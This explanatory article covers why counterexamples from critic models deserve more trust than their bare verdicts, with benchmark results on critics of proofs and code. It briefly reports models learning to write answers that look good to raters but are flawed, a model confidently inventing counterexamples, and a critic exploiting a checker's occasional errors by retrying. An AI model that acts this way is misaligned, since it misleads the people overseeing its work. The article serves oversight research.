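# Trusting a critic model's counterexamples more than its overall verdicts

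## What does a critic model produce, and which parts can be checked?

A critic model, or critic, is an AI model that reads another system's answer, such as a program, proof, summary or research report, and reports what is wrong with it. Many papers call it a verifier. Critics matter for AI oversight because people increasingly cannot judge long or difficult AI answers unaided, and checking a few reported errors is easier than checking the whole answer.

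Researchers at OpenAI made an early case for critic models. Developers often train models on human feedback, which pushes them towards answers that people rate highly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, worried that if the raters do not look carefully, the model may learn to write answers that look good but are systematically flawed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics of model-written code out of a similar concern that this kind of training is limited by how well people can evaluate what the model writes. Critics are meant to help because confirming a reported error should take less effort than finding it.

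The problem has since grown worse because coding agents write more code than people can review thoroughly, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. But showing that a proposed change is wrong usually takes only a few targeted checks. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, describe a separate problem of difficulty, a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer confirm a reference answer or assess a complete solution. A reader who could never certify a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether one disputed step follows from the step before it.

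The judge is whoever decides whether to accept the answer after hearing the critic. The judge can be another model, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in everyday use it is often one person looking at one model's answer.

### Verdict, critique and witness

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list of numbers. The model writes `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which sorts the list in ascending order and takes the second-to-last item. A critic replies, "The code is flawed. It does not remove duplicates, so it goes wrong when the largest value appears twice. Try `[3, 3, 1]`."

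The word "flawed" is the verdict, the critic's overall judgment of the answer, which could also be a score out of ten. The critique is the written account of what is wrong. Here it makes a single claim, about duplicates, though critiques often make several. The list `[3, 3, 1]` is the witness, a specific object offered as evidence of an error that someone can check without judging the whole answer. The function sorts the list into `[1, 3, 3]` and returns 3, but the second-largest distinct value is 1. Because the witness passed its check, it is an upheld witness. The checker is whatever tests the witness, in this case running the program and reading the request, neither of which depends on the critic's opinion.

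Suppose a different critic also answers "flawed", but explains that the function fails on negative numbers and offers `[-1, -2]` as a counterexample. Sorting gives `[-2, -1]` and the function returns −2, which is the right answer, so the counterexample does not work. This is a hallucinated refutation, a reported flaw or counterexample that does not exist or does not work.

Before anyone ran the code, the two replies seemed about equally credible. Each had a plausible explanation and a concrete list, and both verdicts were correct. A specific counterexample therefore deserves no extra trust until someone checks it, because it can be wrong even when the verdict it supports is right. The verdict gives the judge nothing to run, so the judge can only believe it, doubt it, or look up how often this critic has been right before.

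Saunders and colleagues trained a model to produce these outputs as separate tasks. In one, the model said yes or no to whether an answer had flaws. In another, it wrote a critique of an answer, and in a third, it said yes or no to whether a given critique was valid and helpful. The critique task required a critique even when the answer was perfect, so the presence of a critique did not indicate an error.

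Marro and colleagues define a critique more strictly, as a claim together with a witness, meaning evidence sufficient to evaluate the claim. Ordinary critiques contain many remarks, such as "handles edge cases poorly", that come with nothing to check. Their checker works within a fixed budget and returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". They also require the check to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, so an upheld witness means the error is real. If no witness is upheld, that means only that these critics did not establish an error within this budget. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

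Strict soundness is hard to achieve when the checker is a person or another model, so the protocol in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* uses a weaker standard. Acceptance depends only on passed checks, and each check has a bounded chance of letting a false claim through.

A witness can also show that the question is flawed. If the programmer had left out the word "distinct", `[3, 3, 1]` would have revealed two readings of the request, with 3 correct on one and 1 correct on the other. Marro and colleagues put claims that a question is ill-posed in a separate category. If such a claim is upheld, they remove the question and don't judge the answer.

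### What a counterexample has to satisfy

A counterexample is a witness against a general claim. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, the paper behind the REFUTE benchmark of faulty programs, give the definition in a form that covers both code and mathematics. A claim has conditions H and a proposition P, and it holds if every x that meets the conditions also makes the proposition true:

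for all x, H(x) ⇒ P(x)

A counterexample is an x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. For instance, the absolute value function refutes "all continuous functions are differentiable" because it is continuous everywhere but has no derivative at zero.

(Terminology varies between fields. In model checking, which tests whether a system satisfies a logical formula, a witness is evidence that the formula holds and a counterexample is evidence that it fails, as in *Visualising CTL Witnesses and Counterexamples* (2026). In work on critics, "witness" usually means evidence of an error.)

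For the second-largest-value function, H(x) might be "x is a list of numbers with at least two distinct values", and P(x) might be "`sorted(x)[-2]` equals the second-largest distinct value of x". The list `[3, 3, 1]` satisfies H and violates P, so it is a counterexample. The list `[-1, -2]` satisfies both. The list `[5]` makes the program crash, but it is not a counterexample because it has no second-largest value and so fails H.

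Checking a counterexample to a program requires a valid input, the program's actual output on it, and a trusted source for the correct output. Sinha and colleagues supply all three for programming-contest problems. A validator script tests whether the proposed input x* obeys the input constraints, and both the faulty program A and a known correct program A* run on it. The counterexample succeeds if A(x*) ≠ A*(x*).

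Ordinary requests, unlike contest problems, seldom state their input constraints exactly, so a test can be consistent with everything the program does and still use an input the request doesn't cover. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) examines this failure. The same problem can arise in mathematics. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make practice problems by taking a proved theorem, "if H₁(x) and H₂(x), then C(x)", and deleting H₁. Any x* that refutes the shortened claim must violate H₁, because otherwise the original theorem would force C(x*) to be true. So x* doesn't refute the original theorem, which applies only when H₁ holds.

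The actual output is easy to check by running the program. A critic that only reads the code is predicting the output, and the `[-1, -2]` example shows how that prediction can go wrong.

Most of the difficulty sits in the trusted account of the right output. Software testers call the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct the oracle, and the shortage of reliable ones the oracle problem. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, ask what one would point to in defending a pass or a fail, and list seven sources of authority:

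- a description of what the program should do
- a separate implementation
- an earlier version of the same program
- the current code and its existing tests
- criteria that a person supplies
- a model's own knowledge
- built-in signs of trouble, such as a crash

Some of these sources are much stronger than others. If the expected result comes from the current code, it is 3 for `[3, 3, 1]`, and the test misses the bug. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reviews research reporting that model-written tests tend to make this mistake, recording what a program does instead of what its author intended.

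If the expected output comes only from the critic's own knowledge, the program can still be run mechanically, but the comparison is not independent. It shows only that the program's output differs from the critic's answer, so the judge must still decide whether to believe the critic. Even a correct reference program can mislead when a problem allows several right answers, because two different outputs may both be correct. Sinha and colleagues excluded such problems.

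### Kinds of witness, from most to least mechanical

A computer alone can check some witnesses, but others need a reader who knows the field. The table lists them from the most mechanical check to the least.

| Witness | The check | What an upheld witness establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing run | Run the program and compare outputs | The program gives a wrong output on this input, by the chosen standard | Whether the standard is the right one |
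| Formal disproof | A proof assistant checks every inference | The formal statement is false | Whether it matches the claim in ordinary language |
| Named false step | A reader, or sometimes a calculator, examines one step | The argument fails as written | Whether the conclusion is true anyway |
| Quoted passage | Search for the words, then read them in context | The text contains the passage | Whether it conflicts with the answer |
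| Cited source | Find the source, read it and weigh it | The source exists and supports the critic's claim | Whether the source is right |

A failing run ranks above a formal disproof, even though proof assistants are strict, because the run tests the program itself, while the disproof tests a formal translation that someone had to write first. This ranking assumes a decent oracle, and without one a failing run drops well down the list.

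A run can also show conclusively that code violates a specification nobody would have expected. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a task built on push–relabel, a standard algorithm for finding the largest flow through a network. The task's specification treated duplicate connections differently from the textbook definition. Two models wrote the textbook algorithm, and a worker in the system then produced a graph on which the code violated the specification. The counterexample was genuine, but running the code could not show whether a user would have wanted that specification.

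The same system accepts a formal disproof only if Lean, a proof assistant, accepts either a proof of the negation or a concrete example that satisfies every hypothesis and violates the conclusion. Either one must compile against the unchanged original statement. Otherwise, the system marks the disproof as unverified. The prover's instructions in *h1* (2026) describe "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy. As Li and colleagues acknowledge in *Learning to Disprove*, a valid proof that some counterexample exists need not use the object the critic proposed, so it can refute the claim without showing that the proposed object is a counterexample.

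The larger risk is a mismatch between the formal statement and the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample. A critic could correctly disprove this version without disproving Fermat's theorem. An expert would spot this error quickly, but a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematics library. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug.

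In December 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that every smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere (H) also has the standard sphere's smooth structure (P). According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the accompanying papers assert that infinitely many exist. The papers reach the result by two routes, and Morrison (2026) noted in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that only one of them had a Lean proof so far. One checked counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, but it doesn't establish that the second route is correct or that there are infinitely many counterexamples.

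The false steps a critic names vary widely in how easily they can be checked. A few lines of code could check some of those Saunders and colleagues used, such as a wrong digit in the sum of two six-digit numbers, or a clause of a logical formula that a proposed solution fails to satisfy. Checking a doubtful inference in a research proof takes someone who knows the subject. Even when the critic is right about the step, the theorem may still be true and the gap easy to repair. So a false step counts fully against an answer that had to be a proof, but much less against one that only had to reach the right conclusion.

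When a critique quotes a text, a program can check only whether the quoted words appear in it. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised the setting of a story as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the setting was a video game. A text search confirms that the story contains the phrase "Minecraft Steve", but a reader has to judge whether this makes the summary wrong or just incomplete.

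When a critic cites a source, the judge also has to decide whether to trust that source. Partly for this reason, Sinha and colleagues avoided fact-checking and chose programs, where it is clear what would make a claim true or false. If a critic accurately cites a real article against a correct answer, the citation passes every mechanical test and still misleads the judge.

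## Why can a checked counterexample settle more than a verdict?

Calling an answer correct usually means claiming that something holds in every case. A program is correct if it gives the right output on every valid input, and a proof is correct if every step follows. A single counterexample disproves such a claim. The second-largest-value function returned 3 for `[3, 3, 1]`, so it is incorrect no matter how many other lists it handles properly.

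Passing many cases doesn't prove that a rule always holds. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for all forty values of n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The second-largest-value function works on every list whose largest value appears once, so a tester could run it on a million lists of random decimals without seeing the bug. Namjoshi and Zuck, in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, recall Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none.

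Testing every case proves a claim, but this is rarely practical. A function of one 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take roughly 585 years. Fewer tests can still provide evidence if they are a random sample of the inputs that matter. A program that fails on 1% of those inputs has only about a 5% chance of passing 300 such tests in a row, so 300 passes are decent evidence that failures are rare, though a rare failure can still be serious.

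A critic can often support a verdict of "flawed" with a single counterexample, because that verdict claims only that at least one fault exists. A verdict of "correct" claims that there are no faults, so accepting it takes either a complete proof or trust in the critic.

Whether a single example can refute a claim or prove it depends on the form of the claim. If an answer says that an equation has a whole-number solution, finding one solution proves it, but no list of failed attempts refutes it.

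### Short certificates

One counterexample is enough, but it may be hard to find or check. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, treats finding and checking as separate questions. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. It belongs to coNP if every "no" has such a certificate. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

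The standard example is satisfiability, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can take values that make the whole formula true. For "(a or b) and (not-a or b)" the answer is yes, and "b is true" is the certificate. Adding "and not-b" changes the answer to no, and no single setting can prove that. A sceptic can check it by trying all four settings of the two variables, but a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ settings.

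A logical proof can certify a "no" answer, and each step is easy to check. But Namjoshi and Zuck note that nobody can guarantee a short one. If short proofs always existed, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt.

Searching for bugs has the same structure. If a program runs quickly and its wrong outputs are quick to recognise, the question "Does this program give a wrong output on some input of at most n bits?" is in NP, and a failing input is the certificate. A judge can therefore reasonably ask a critic that reports a bug for a short failing input to check, but a critic that correctly reports no bugs may have no short proof to offer.

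It is still unproven that finding certificates is ever much harder than checking them. This is the P versus NP problem, which was open in late November 2026 according to *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026). Most computer scientists believe that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. If they are wrong and P equals NP, then finding a counterexample and confirming that none exists would both be easy in theory, and refutation would lose this computational advantage. The advantage might survive in practice, since Basu and Sabin point out that a proof that P equals NP need not supply a usable shortcut.

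### Programs that return evidence with their answers

Programmers had trouble with verdicts given without evidence long before language models. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes a case from LEDA, a software library for problems about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. In 1991 LEDA gained a program that decided whether a graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent the developers a drawing, with no crossings, of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. The developers took some days to find the bug.

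Users had accepted the program's verdicts partly because its algorithm was well known to be correct, but a programmer had made a mistake in implementing it. The drawing settled the matter without anyone having to look at the code.

The developers concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way that the user can easily check. LEDA's planarity test now backs a "no" by pointing to a part of the graph that has one of two forbidden shapes. McConnell and colleagues call this kind of method a certifying algorithm. For an input x it returns an output y and a witness w, and a separate checker accepts only if w proves that y is right for x. (These witnesses support an answer, whereas a critic's witness counts against one.)

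Their simplest example is the problem of colouring the points of a graph red and green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. The witness for "yes" is the colouring. The witness for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of lines, such as a triangle. If one corner of a triangle is red, the next must be green and the third red, but the third corner is joined to the first. A user who follows this argument can accept the "no" without knowing how the program found the loop, or why every uncolourable graph contains one. Similarly, a judge can accept a critic's counterexample without knowing how the critic found it.

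In the colouring problem, confirming is about as easy as refuting because both answers have short witnesses, but in some other problems confirming is harder. A graph is 3-connected if removing any two points leaves it in one piece. Two points whose removal splits the graph are enough to refute 3-connectivity. By 2010, algorithms could decide the question in time proportional to the size of the graph, but the best known way to certify a "yes" took time proportional to the square of the number of points.

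*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) mainly studies programs that return only a verdict. Its checker can run the program again on other inputs and compare the results. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, the checker very probably accepts if the program is right on every input, and very probably rejects if the output being checked is wrong. If that output is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject.

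A grant summary on Grantome gives the example of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program says "yes" and supplies the matching, anyone can check it. If the program says "no", the checker can test it as follows:

1. The checker secretly picks one of the two graphs at random.
2. It shuffles that graph's labels and asks the program whether the result matches the first graph.
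3. A correct program says "yes" if the checker picked the first graph and "no" if it picked the second.

But if the program was wrong and the two graphs are really the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue about which one the checker picked, so the program can only guess. Its chance of guessing right in all twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

Bare verdicts can therefore sometimes be tested. But this test relies on a special feature of the problem, and nobody has an equivalent test for a critic's verdict on a research report.

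### Witness-admitting domains and sound checks

Marro and colleagues apply these ideas to critics. They call a subject area witness-admitting if incorrect answers in it have witnesses, which are objects that prove an error and that someone can verify from a local excerpt of the answer. Mathematics and programming mostly qualify. A witness could be a failing test, a false step, two lines that contradict each other, or a condition that should hold throughout a computation but fails at some point. Matters of taste don't qualify, and neither do claims that something exists when the answer gives no way to construct it.

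A checker is sound if it never accepts an invalid witness, which keeps false alarms from getting through. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a checker that rejects everything is sound. Namjoshi and Zuck therefore also want checkers to be as complete as possible. A checker is complete if every true claim has some witness that it accepts, and an incomplete checker can reject real errors.

A sound check must hold up no matter who supplies the witness. *iSMC* (2026), which concerns software that proves its results to a sceptical checker, defines soundness as meaning that no prover, honest or dishonest, can get a false claim accepted. In *Self-Proving Models*, a method described in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, soundness must hold against every prover, but the model only has to convince the checker often enough on average.

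A judge who can check a counterexample needs to trust the checker rather than the critic's competence or honesty. This helps when the checker is much simpler than the critic. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) reports that the checker for one of the more complex algorithms in the LEDA library fits on one page, and develops a way to prove such checkers correct.

A counterexample can be valid even if the critic's reasoning for it contains a mistake. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tests models on research-level conjectures, instructs the reviewing model to treat the derivation that comes with a counterexample as untrusted. The reviewer has to check the conjecture's conditions and recompute the decisive quantities from the original definitions.

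### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much a check can add. Suppose that 30% of a system's answers are flawed. A critic flags 80% of the flawed answers and 20% of the correct ones, and gives a counterexample each time. Half of its counterexamples against flawed answers work, and for simplicity, assume the checker judges all the counterexamples against flawed answers correctly. No counterexample against a correct answer works, but the checker wrongly passes 1% of them.

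Out of 1,000 answers, one would expect:

| What the judge learns | Flawed answers | Correct answers | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| The critic says "flawed" | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| The witness is upheld | 120 | 1.4 | 99% |
| The witness fails | 120 | 138.6 | 46% |
| The critic raises no flag | 60 | 560 | 10% |

The critic flags 80% of 300 flawed answers, which is 240, and 20% of 700 correct ones, which is 140. If all we know is that the critic flagged an answer, the chance that it is flawed is therefore 240 / (240 + 140), or 63%. Half of the 240 counterexamples to flawed answers work and pass the check, which is 120. The checker also passes 1% of the 140 counterexamples to correct answers, which is 1.4. If an answer's counterexample passes the check, the chance that the answer is flawed is therefore 120 / 121.4, or 99%.

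Among the answers whose counterexample fails the check, 120 are flawed and 138.6 are correct, so 46% are flawed (120 / 258.6). The critic doesn't flag the remaining 60 flawed and 560 correct answers, so 10% of the unflagged answers are flawed (60 / 620).

Most of the final confidence that the answer is flawed comes from the check, which is easier to see using odds. The odds of a flaw start at 3 to 7. A flag is four times as likely for a flawed answer as for a correct one (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds by 4. An upheld witness is fifty times as likely when the flagged answer is flawed as when it is correct (50% against 1%), so it multiplies the odds by another 50.

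If the critic instead flagged every answer, its verdict would tell us nothing, and the chance of a flaw would stay at 30%. But if half its counterexamples against the 300 flawed answers worked, the checker would uphold those 150 and only 7 of the 700 against correct answers. An answer with an upheld counterexample would then have a 150 / 157, or 96%, chance of being flawed.

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a small model only on counterexamples to false claims. They then tested it on 347 true theorems, using the same style of prompt as in training. Before training, the model had recognised 27% of them as true. Afterwards it recognised none and confidently made up counterexamples instead. Its verdicts alone were uninformative, but a good checker could still pick out the counterexamples that worked.

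A failed counterexample does not show that the answer is correct. In this example, 46% of answers are still wrong when the counterexample fails, because the critic often detects a real error and then gives a bad example of it. That compares with 30% of answers the critic has not reviewed and 10% of those it let pass.

Marro and colleagues have a category for answers that contain an error other than the one the critic named. They count the critique as rejected, so the answer wins that round. That seems a fair way to score critics, but someone who has to rely on the answer should probably have it checked again.

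### When the checker makes mistakes

All of this depends on how rarely the checker passes an invalid counterexample. The next table varies the share of counterexamples against correct answers that the checker wrongly passes, and keeps everything else in the example fixed.

| Bad witnesses passed | Chance of a flaw if upheld | Chance of a flaw if the witness fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 46% |
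| 1% | 99% | 46% |
| 10% | 90% | 49% |
| 20% | 81% | 52% |
| 50% | 63% | 63% |
| 80% | 52% | 81% |

At 50% the advantage disappears. The checker passes half of the witnesses whether the answer is flawed or correct, so its decision carries no information and the judge is back to the 63% given by the verdict alone. Above 50%, an upheld witness is a reason to trust the answer more.

The table slightly understates how often an upheld counterexample means a real flaw, because a careless checker would probably also pass some of the bad counterexamples against flawed answers. If it passed half of all bad counterexamples, an upheld one would mean a flaw with probability 180 / 250, or 72%. The advantage would then shrink more slowly and disappear only when the checker passes everything.

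Some real checkers are close to the top of the table. Zouak and colleagues tested proposed counterexamples to mathematical claims with a separate short program for each claim. One author then reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions by hand. Of 101 upheld counterexamples, 99 were valid, and of 76 rejected ones, 74 were invalid. About 2% of upheld counterexamples were therefore invalid, compared with 1.4 / 121.4, or about 1.2%, in the worked example. The programs upheld 2 of the 76 invalid counterexamples in the sample, or 2.6%, though this rate depends on how many rejected counterexamples the sample happened to include.

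A language model acting as the checker can do much worse. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that such a checker may reject good arguments and miss bad ones when it works near the limit of its competence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the answers the checker accepted were hardly more accurate than those it rejected, which roughly matches the 50% row.

A checker with a low average error rate can still fail against a persistent critic. Suppose the checker passes 1% of bad witnesses at random, and a critic may keep submitting new ones against the same correct answer. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A critic that learns which mistakes the checker makes could succeed more often. This is why the formal definition of soundness covers every possible prover, and why a low error rate measured on one critic's witnesses may not apply to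 another's.

A second checker can help. Namjoshi and Zuck observe that even trusted checking tools have bugs, but that a certificate depends only on the specification, so people can check the same certificate with several tools. If two checkers each pass 10% of bad witnesses and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, which would raise the 90% in the table back to 99%. Two copies of the same language model are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

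## How often is a verdict right for the wrong reason?

In the worked example above, the critic correctly rejected 240 flawed answers, but half of its counterexamples against them didn't work, a proportion invented for the example. Several research groups have tried to measure the real proportion by scoring critics twice, once on the verdict alone and once on whether the critic's reason matches the error that experts found.

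*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for university-level mathematics. Its VerifierBench contains 888 model-written proofs for problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a student contest. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof and marked fatal errors, which break the argument, and recoverable errors, which are local slips that a small correction would fix.

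One of the proofs is meant to show that, of all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. It shows that if a shortest curve exists, it must be a circle, and then concludes that the circle is the shortest. The experts marked this last step as fatal because the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. (By the same reasoning, 1 would be the largest whole number, because every whole number above 1 has a larger square and so can't be the largest.) An earlier step mixed up two conventions about which way a perpendicular vector points, an error the experts marked as recoverable.

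The critic sees the problem and the proof and lists the errors it finds. An empty list counts as a verdict of "correct". After scoring the verdicts, Kong and colleagues had another model, gpt-oss-120b, compare each critique with the experts' notes. This second assessment is meta-verification. For a flawed proof it gives:

- 1 if the critic finds every error that matters and makes no significant false complaint
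- 0.75 if it finds the fatal error but misses a smaller one, or adds a few minor false complaints
- 0.5 if it rejects the proof but misses the fatal error, or buries it under false complaints
- 0 if it accepts the proof

Comparing a critique with an answer key is much easier than finding the errors. When marking critiques, gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, but as a critic it rejected only 38.7% of the flawed proofs.

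The table gives results for six of the eleven critics. The last column shows the average credit for a correct rejection, which is the score with credit for reasons divided by the share of flawed proofs rejected.

| Critic | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score with credit for reasons | Average credit for a correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 | 0.75 |
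| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 | 0.92 |

GPT-5.5-xhigh, which is GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort turned up, rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and scored 55.1 once its reasons counted. Its correct rejections therefore earned about 0.75 credit on average. Because the grading gives partial credit, the share with a poor reason could be anywhere from none to about half. The average would be 0.75 if every correct rejection found the fatal error but missed something smaller, or if half earned full marks and the other half missed the fatal error completely.

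Averaged over all eleven critics, the true-negative rate (the share of flawed proofs that a critic rejects) fell from 57.5% to 45.2% when a rejection counted only if the critic's reason for it was also right.

Claude Opus 4.8 lost the least credit. It averaged 0.92 on its correct rejections, so at most about 15% of them can have earned only half marks. But it accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs, and the ones it rejected may have had the most obvious errors. A critic that rejects only proofs with obvious errors will usually give the right reason, so this result doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 was better at explaining errors in general.

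Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted about half of the flawed proofs, and gpt-oss-120b and Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted about 61%. Even GPT-5.5-xhigh missed 112 flawed proofs in the run that Kong and colleagues analysed. About two-thirds of those 112 contained a reasoning error, such as a circular argument, a false claim or an unjustified leap. Another fifth had a structural fault, such as a missing part of the argument.

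These rates come from deliberately difficult cases. Kong and colleagues had one model judge each candidate proof several times and kept the proofs on which its verdicts varied. Critics would presumably do better on ordinary student homework.

They might also do better now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models than those tested. Their reasons may not improve as fast as their verdicts, though. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5-xhigh, the share of flawed proofs rejected rose from 65.0% to 73.3%, but the average credit for a correct rejection fell from 0.78 to 0.75. That is only one upgrade, and the newer model may have been rejecting proofs with subtler errors.

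### What the expert labels can miss

A critic can lose credit on this test for finding a real error that the experts overlooked. The marking model is told to treat the experts' labels as the truth and not to regrade the proof, so an objection to a step they left unmarked normally counts as a false complaint. On a flawed proof, this can reduce the credit from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5. If the experts marked the whole proof correct, the critic gets 0. The 96.7% agreement doesn't rule this problem out, because it shows only that the marking model follows the labels well, and the labels may be incomplete.

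The one exception is that the marking model doesn't penalise a critic merely for raising an unlabelled problem after the first fatal error, because the experts did not have to record errors beyond that point.

The experts had some chance to catch the errors that the critics caught. While labelling each proof, they had several model-written assessments to consult, which they were told not to trust by default, and they flagged uncertain cases for discussion. Errors that models could easily see would probably have come up, but subtle ones might not have.

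A critic can also lose credit for describing the right error but naming the wrong step, because the marking rules require the same step as well as the same reason. But if a proof assumes in step 4 that a set is finite and relies on this in step 6, a critic could reasonably name either step.

On the other hand, a critic that rejects a flawed proof for completely mistaken reasons still gets half marks. If it got none, the average fall would be larger than 12.3 points. The half marks probably matter more than the missing labels, because they apply to every such rejection, while a missing label lowers a critic's score only when it finds an error that the experts missed.

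Kong and colleagues count a proof as flawed if the experts marked any error in it, even a single recoverable slip. If the circle proof had established that a shortest curve exists, its mistake about the perpendicular vector would still have made it flawed. A critic that noticed the mistake, decided it was harmless and left it off the list would then have accepted a "flawed" proof. Some of the apparent over-acceptance may just come from critics applying a more relaxed standard. GPT-5.5-xhigh was too strict instead, and often rejected correct proofs over customary omissions or notation.

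### Finding the error as well as the flaw

Other tests, scored differently, show a similar gap. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 model-written solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Human annotators spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions. A solution counts as correct only if every step is correct.

To score the verdict, Pandit and colleagues asked a critic to judge every step and counted the solution as rejected if the critic rejected any step. Under this lenient rule, the verdict is still right if the real mistake is in step 7 and the critic wrongly objects to step 3. In a separate task the critic had to name the first wrong step, or say that there was none.

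GPT-5 scored 89.5 on the verdict and 69.7 on locating the first error, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5 and 52.5. These are balanced F1 scores, which combine performance on correct and flawed solutions and are low if either is low. A critic that accepts everything scores 0. The shared scale makes the verdict and first-error scores easier to compare than in some other studies. But Pandit and colleagues used different prompts for the two tasks, which may explain part of the gap. A critic can also identify the right step but misunderstand what is wrong with it, so the first-error score doesn't measure whether its reason was right.

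*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) has five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban (a constructed language), and include some law questions. Models first classified each solution as correct or flawed. For the flawed solutions, a Claude model then judged whether the models had described the same error as an expert.

The table shows the best model result on some of these tasks. The comparison column shows how well a human or other baseline matched the expert descriptions.

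| Material | Verdict (F1) | Naming the error (accuracy) | Comparison for naming the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam answers | 0.937 | 0.804 | 0.344, one clinician |
| Graduate-level science answers | 0.799 | 0.691 | 0.785, o3 with the correct solution beside it |
| Mathematics answers | 0.872 | 0.874 | 0.905, o3 with the correct solution beside it |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.970 | 0.768 | 0.596, human experts |
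| Arguments that judge the program rightly for the wrong reason | not scored | 0.401 | 0.264, human experts |

The F1 score mainly reflects how well a model recognises correct solutions, while the accuracy figure covers only flawed ones, so subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake. The two numbers are almost equal on the mathematics answers, but that doesn't mean the models always rejected solutions for the right reason. Comparing models within a column is safer. On the science answers, GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but clearly worse at naming the error.

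The comparison column also helps test the measure. For the science answers, Recchia and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, both the correct and the flawed solution and asked it for the first error. Its answer matched the solution author's only 78.5% of the time. With the correct solution available, o3 should rarely have struggled to find an error, so a good part of the remaining 21.5% probably reflects reasonable disagreement about which error comes first. The best critic without the correct solution scored 69.1%, which looks much better against 78.5% than against 100%.

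The last row matters most for a judge. Recchia and colleagues took arguments that classified a program correctly but misidentified what was wrong with it, and asked models and human experts to describe the fault in the argument. The best model did so correctly in 40.1% of cases, and human experts in 26.4%. Skilled programmers also disagreed a good deal about these cases, so some of the misses may reflect differences in wording. Even so, a judge who reads a plausible critique with a correct verdict seems quite unlikely to notice if the reason is wrong.

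*RealCritic* (2025) proposes a "closed-loop" test, which scores a critique by whether a correction based on it reaches the right answer. The critique doesn't have to match an expert's description of the error. But a capable model can ignore a bad critique and solve the problem from scratch, which makes the critique look useful.

### Whether models verify worse than they solve

The evidence is mixed on whether models find it easier to judge an answer than to solve the problem themselves. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026) reports that models are often less accurate at verifying than at solving the same tasks, including multiple-choice questions, programs and multi-step problems. They accept right answers more reliably than they reject wrong ones, and they miss small errors in answers that are nearly right. Explicit marking criteria help. But Pandit and colleagues found that judging the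 steps of olympiad solutions was consistently easier for models than solving the problems.

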